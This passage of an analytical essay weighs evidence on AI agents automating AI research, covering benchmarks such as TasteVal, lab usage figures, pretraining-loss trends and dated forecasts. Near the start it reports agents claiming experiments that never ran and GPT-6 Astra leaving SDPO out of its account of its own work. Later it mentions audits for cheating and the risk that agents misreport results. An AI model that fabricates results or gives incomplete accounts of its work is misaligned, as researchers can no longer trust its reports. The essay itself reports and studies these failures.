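One possible reason is that the task in InnovationEval was to raise a number. Repeated runs can do that, but they would have helped much less with a paper that an expert was going to read closely. The harnesses and instructions also differed, though, and a target number cannot be the only cause of false claims. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra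 did best, but none of the nine agents' 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents claimed to have run experiments that never happened. The article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's story, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that fabrication remains common in some settings.

### Knowing the answer was not enough

While Epoch AI was finishing its report, newer models came out that had probably learned about SDPO in training. Their runs therefore tested whether agents could implement a good idea they already knew, rather than come up with it themselves.

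GPT-6 Astra earned the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the starting code for that name but did not mention SDPO in its account of the work. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. Epoch AI separately gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

Poor execution can therefore lead to poor judgment. Fable 5.1 abandoned an approach that was known to work, presumably because its version or its experiments were flawed. To recognise a dead end, a researcher has to tell whether an idea is bad or was just tested badly. The agents in the shadow evaluation may have made the same mistake when they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small trials.

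People also struggle to reproduce published results, as Hyperband's inventors did on CIFAR-10, so falling short of SDPO's published score is not a failure unique to AI. InnovationEval has covered only one human discovery so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### Better experiments than the experts

The most encouraging evidence is about experiment design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, directed the same coding agent under the same conditions. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

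The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 GPU-hours. The main measure compares how much GPU time the best expert attempt and the model need to reach the same score, normally the final score of whichever did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs}}$$

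A model that takes 20 hours to match the result an expert reaches in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The low end of that range is slightly above the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

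Final scores relative to the experts', however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two findings are compatible if progress within a run slows down, because a small advantage in score can then look like a large saving in time. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score of 1.1 is only 10 percent higher than the expert's.

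The set-up also made dishonesty less useful, because the final score came from test data the model never saw, and a lucky validation result would not reliably carry over. A later audit flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 for cheating.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose every question, gave each a numerical score and picked tasks for their quick feedback, so a model could succeed without being able to identify what makes a finding worth publishing. Their results therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 has overcome the failures of Opus 4.8. Running Opus 5.5 on new unpublished papers would show how much of the difference in results comes from the model and how much from the easier task.

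### The next step in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a test of smaller decisions. Anthropic searched records of its researchers' work with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, in sessions about problems such as training runs that kept crashing. It then gave different Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

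Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had won 64 percent. With 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of about four points. If the two sets of judgments are independent, the 13-point rise is about twice the standard error of the difference. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The percentages do not show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so a model could win with an ordinary suggestion. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that sounded like its own. These problems affect the comparison between Claude models less, because all of them faced the same cases.

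The test covers single steps inside an investigation a person had already chosen. A project consists of many such steps, but the Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluation made many sensible local repairs without reconsidering the project as a whole. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It argues that AI could still speed up research a great deal, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

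### When the harness prevents a change of course

Some of an agent's stubbornness may come from the instructions people give it. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, an agent designed an image classifier whose attention compares the network's features but never positions in the picture. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea produced about 80 percent of the total gain on CIFAR-10, and dozens of later experiments achieved little.

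The harness kept a change only if it immediately improved the score. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by half a point on their own but raise it by two points together. An agent that tests them one at a time under this rule will reject both. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to this rule, and the rest to its caution after bold ideas had failed and its tendency to favor familiar papers.

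Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and let it make larger changes to the code. Because they changed several things at once and had no comparison run, nobody knows which change helped. A better harness might have prevented some of the wasted experiments, but it is unlikely to be a complete solution, because the agents in the shadow evaluation were free to start again and still kept to their original approach.

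The agent also rediscovered several established results on its own and overturned one standard design choice that did not suit this unusual type of network. But when the researchers later asked for bolder ideas and listed five examples, the agent tried versions of all five, so it is hard to say how much of the new direction was its own.

### Choosing the question

An agent can easily write down research questions, but finding ones that matter is hard. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science has different standards from machine learning, but the result fits the strong performance on TasteVal, where people supplied the problems.

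Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tried to leave more of the choice of question to an agent. In the first of 13 development runs, the instructions named no field. The agent listed two questions, chose a classical probability problem and used about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. When the instructions specified computer science, most of the chosen studies concerned computer systems or tools for AI. In one run, seven of the 15 proposed questions were about compression, storage or similar topics, which resembled the limits Fujimura had placed on the agent's own computer use.

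Changing one or two sentences of the instructions coincided with large shifts in topic. After Fujimura suggested looking for societal problems that open data could help with, 14 of the next 15 questions concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study how chemicals in drinking water are monitored. The model was the same as in the previous two runs, but other parts of the instructions had also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that the agent's choice of topic depended heavily on the prompt.

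The final system ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and completed five studies without research advice from people during the runs. Fujimura reported all five, which avoids the selective reporting that makes many demonstrations hard to interpret, but decided to count one of them, a pilot, after seeing three of the later results. The agent proposed 77 questions in total. A second model criticised the leading candidates, and in every run its criticism changed how the chosen study made comparisons or measurements. A third model then reran the work and found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the agent corrected them.

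People still supplied much of the judgment in advance. The procedure for finding a question was about 2,400 words long. The agent was to start from recent technologies, discard questions whose answers followed from definitions, and rate the rest for qualities such as importance and novelty. These rules came from mistakes Fujimura had seen in earlier runs. They may help an agent avoid bad questions without enabling it to recognise an unusually good one.

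The evidence on quality is also weak because only AI reviewers judged Fujimura's five papers, which they placed at or near workshop level. In the shadow evaluation, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. Experts in the relevant fields would need to read Fujimura's papers to determine whether the agent chose research questions worth answering.

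## What the record predicts for the pace of AI research

Neither of the two simple forecasts drawn from this history fits the evidence well. One is that automation has disappointed four times and will disappoint again. The other is that language model agents are so unlike the earlier tools that the record is irrelevant.

### Four cases as a reference class

A forecaster can treat the four lines of work as a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose success rate gives a starting estimate for the next one. After s successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

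$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

None of the four attempts took over the research, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a fifth a 1/6 chance, or about 17 percent. But the four were not independent. Quoc Le co-wrote the papers on Google's first architecture search, AutoML-Zero and Lion, and three of the four lines of work tested candidates on CIFAR-10. The estimate depends mostly on how the forecaster counts attempts. Counting the four as one raises the chance to 1/3, while counting every published search separately lowers it almost to zero.

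The rule also treats success as all or nothing, so a tool that did nine-tenths of the research would count as a failure even though it could speed up progress enormously. Agents have already spread much further than their predecessors. In the survey of authors at two conferences in 2019 and 2020, at most about 7 percent used methods such as Bayesian optimization. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026.

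The record is still relevant, because agents have repeated some of the earlier failures. The speedups that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to find in METR's test were selection noise, and a training method that agents had developed on small models brought no measurable gain in Anthropic's production system. Someone familiar with the older projects could have predicted both results.

The causes of the earlier shortfalls are therefore a better guide than their number, even though those causes are uncertain for several projects. Agents have greatly widened the search space, but they have done less to reduce the resources that evaluation requires or to supply missing judgment. Simple arithmetic can partly show how much faster research becomes when only some of its obstacles shrink.

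### Speeding up half the work

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If tasks that take up half of research time become ten times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so research speeds up only about 1.8 times (Amdahl's law).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if AI takes no time |
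|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Anthropic has already run into this limit. As agents produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

The formula assumes that each project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but people tend to do more of a task when it becomes faster. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this point to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If coding had taken half of their time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. The eightfold increase means that coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time, that extra code usefully replaced other work, or that much of the extra code had little value.

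Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's note raised the possibility that a team tests more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

### When compute becomes the limit

Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and faster researchers do not produce more chips. Economists describe such combinations with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Let Y be the rate of research progress, L the labour of people and agents, K the compute available for experiments, and a the weight on labour. Then

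$$Y = \left[a\,L^{\rho} + (1-a)\,K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory will use about 2 percent more compute per unit of labour. If σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing. The table gives both inputs equal weight and increases labour while holding compute fixed.

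| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same 1.8 as Amdahl's law, which is the special case ρ = −1. Compute therefore limits automated research only if σ is below 1. In that case, even unlimited labour hits a ceiling until the laboratory gets more chips.

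The best-known attempt to measure σ produced two incompatible estimates. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This put σ at about 2.6, which suggested that labour and compute were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment had become more expensive, and the estimate fell to about zero.

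Which of the two answers is right depends on whether results from small experiments transfer to larger scale. If they do, researchers can respond to a shortage of chips by thinking harder and running smaller tests, but if only tests near full size can be trusted, more thinking won't make up for the missing chips. Four companies over ten years is also very little data, and almost all of it comes from before agents could do useful research.

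When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, it inadvertently provided some evidence that its compute is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent the following week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, although we can't infer σ from this.

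### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Both companies have published figures on how much their researchers use agents, OpenAI in September 2026 and Anthropic in June.

| Company and measurement | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent runtime | 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday | Time that agents spend running, not work completed |
| OpenAI, spending on agents | More than $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Use of the models, valued at public prices |
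| OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025 | Number of experiments, not their value |
| OpenAI, success on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July 2026 at several levels of difficulty | How often agents complete assigned tasks, as judged by an AI classifier |
| OpenAI, successful tasks of 4–8 hours | More than half needed at least one intervention | How much people still have to steer |
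| Anthropic, merged code | 8 times as much per engineer per day as in 2024 | Quantity of code |
| Anthropic, speeding up a small training program | From about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | Optimising fixed code that has an automatic test |
| Anthropic, staff survey in March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times the output | Opinions of 130 employees |

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the runtime figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours. Agents often run in parallel and start further agents, and many of their hours may duplicate each other or lead nowhere, so the figure does not mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

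The spending is easier to interpret, because companies rarely spend this much on something useless. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher, and the heaviest users' agents cost about six times as much. But OpenAI presumably pays less than the public price, and it has other reasons to encourage the use of agents because it sells them.

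Experiments per person rose as agents spread, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew considerably, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction, while technical help and monitoring of training runs grew noticeably. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents have removed a real nuisance, but technical help, monitoring runs and fixing broken experiments all belong to the middle of the research loop.

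Anthropic reports that Claude made a program 52 times faster, the most impressive result in the table. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster, so Claude is clearly much better than people at this task. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve saved only 1 percent on Gemini's training code, which people had already optimised.

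Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff's fourfold estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI helping as much as if employees did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, and describes a gain that large as very unlikely. All the figures in the table are compatible with a smaller gain, and none of them measures how fast the resulting models improve.

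### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer because it tracked the capabilities of successive models. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the doubled pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

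Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling to what it implies about labour. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods, which make the same compute go further. If methods used to supply half of the growth and compute still grows at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times. With equal weights on labour and compute and σ equal to 1, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour input must have grown by

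$$2^2 \text{ to } 3^2 = 4 \text{ to } 9 \text{ times}$$

Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

A lower σ gives a very different result. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, adding labour alone can never quite double the rate at which methods improve, let alone triple it. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, either compute has limited progress less than a σ of 0.5 implies, or agents have also got more out of the available compute by choosing better experiments and writing faster code.

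METR's attribution to AI is the weaker part of the finding, because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic's doubling may be the same effect of reinforcement learning arriving later. Epoch AI likewise dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index of the best models to April 2024. Agents could not contribute much to research until well after that, so a laboratory can evidently double its pace without them.

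dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits it quite well. With so few models, several stories fit. The acceleration itself is probably real, but the public evidence leaves a wide range for the agents' share of it.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

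Pretraining is a harder test for agents because a trustworthy experiment can be very expensive. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories should use pretraining loss to track progress and agree on limits.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute a language model's loss, or log-perplexity. The model reads text it was not trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text.

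Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the public models among the 13 that OpenAI had listed since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the yearly improvement went from about 2 percent to

$$1 - e^{-0.156} \approx 14\%$$

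Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have flattened the curve. Either compute grew much faster or something else changed. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model used.

The sevenfold figure is high partly because the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress during that time came mainly from reasoning and other later training.

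gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had unused room to scale up. On this account, ordinary human research and spare compute explain most of the break.

A rough calculation shows how much such a delay could matter. The fitted lines imply that the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. If half of the recent fall came from research that people had done during the earlier period, counting that half there would reduce the acceleration from sevenfold to about twofold.

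Agents also probably came into heavy use too late to have caused the initial break. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and that total agent runtime did not exceed human working time until June. Most of the research behind a model released in March must have been finished before then. Agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, but nothing published separates their contribution from that of people, data and chips.

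A smaller doubt is that the test text is short and comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Adding more code to the training data would also lower the loss on code more than it improved the model in general. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data contributed more to pretraining progress than better model recipes.

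Broader measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR tentatively attributes the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A model with better pretraining may gain less from writing out its reasoning, so its overall score rises less than expected from its loss.

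Loss misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that even at a fixed loss, open reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best open models overall.

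OpenAI's record is therefore strong evidence that pretraining has sped up, but weak evidence that agents are the reason. It does rule out one pessimistic interpretation of the past, that no improvements to pretraining were left for humans or machines to find.

### Forecasts with dates

The published forecasts differ by years, partly because they refer to different things.

| Forecast | Made in | What it predicts | Date |
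|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simplified AI Futures model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| OpenAI's target | Autumn 2025 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd's extrapolation | November 2026 | Claude leads research inside Anthropic, then nearly full automation | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year |
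| Pachocki | November 2026 | A burst of advances in pretraining methods | Possibly 2027 |

The AI Futures model comes from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. METR's *Notes* list Kwa's version, which has only eight parameters. That version predates most of this year's evidence of acceleration, so 2032 now looks late as a central estimate. Todd's dates, which Mowshowitz reports, come from extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, without hitting a new limit. This assumption needs the most evidence because earlier projects repeatedly hit such limits.

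The narrow search space of earlier attempts is the weakest reason to expect a delay, because an agent can already edit any part of a training program. The record suggests that good changes near existing designs will come quickly. If they also run out quickly, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, forecasts should allow for bursts of progress. A linear extrapolation from one burst, such as the nine months since February, will overstate the long-run pace if no further burst follows.

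Evaluation time puts a firmer limit on the earliest dates. gw mentions outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. About sixteen months remain until the end of March 2028, so a laboratory that runs them one after another can complete four or five. That leaves few chances to learn from one full-size model before training the next. Mid-sized experiments and parallel runs provide more information, and work that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making code faster, can advance without waiting. But if only large tests settle which pretraining ideas work, the dates in 2027 require either much more compute or much better predictions from small models. METR's expenditure horizons of a few thousand dollars suggest that agents working alone were far from that point in mid-2026, although newer models would do better.

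AI's lack of judgment matters more for forecasts that require more of the AI. OpenAI's target keeps people in charge, so a system could meet it while they still chose the questions and decided which results to trust. Ninety-nine percent automation would leave people almost no room to do either. The shadow evaluation and InnovationEval both found serious weaknesses in AI's open-ended work. Anthropic found another when it examined 127 moments where a researcher's next move had been good. Its models suggested a better move only about 20 percent of the time, far less often than in cases chosen because the researcher had gone wrong.

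Research could still accelerate greatly even if agents have poor judgment. Anthropic suggests that setting direction may be a single-digit percentage of the work. If people do 5 percent of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research could go up to twenty times faster, by Amdahl's law. People would then have to direct twenty times as many projects in the same time, and they would need enough compute to run them. If agents pursue bad ideas or misreport results, people will also have to spend longer checking, which will increase their share of the work. If that share reaches 20 percent, research could go at most five times faster.

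These constraints make OpenAI's March 2028 target more plausible than full automation by the end of 2027. OpenAI could meet its target even if agents still have gaps in judgment, and it has time for several large training runs before then. Full automation would require agents to overcome both remaining constraints within about a year. Research could still become several times faster before either milestone, as long as people keep supplying the judgment and enough useful experiments stay small.
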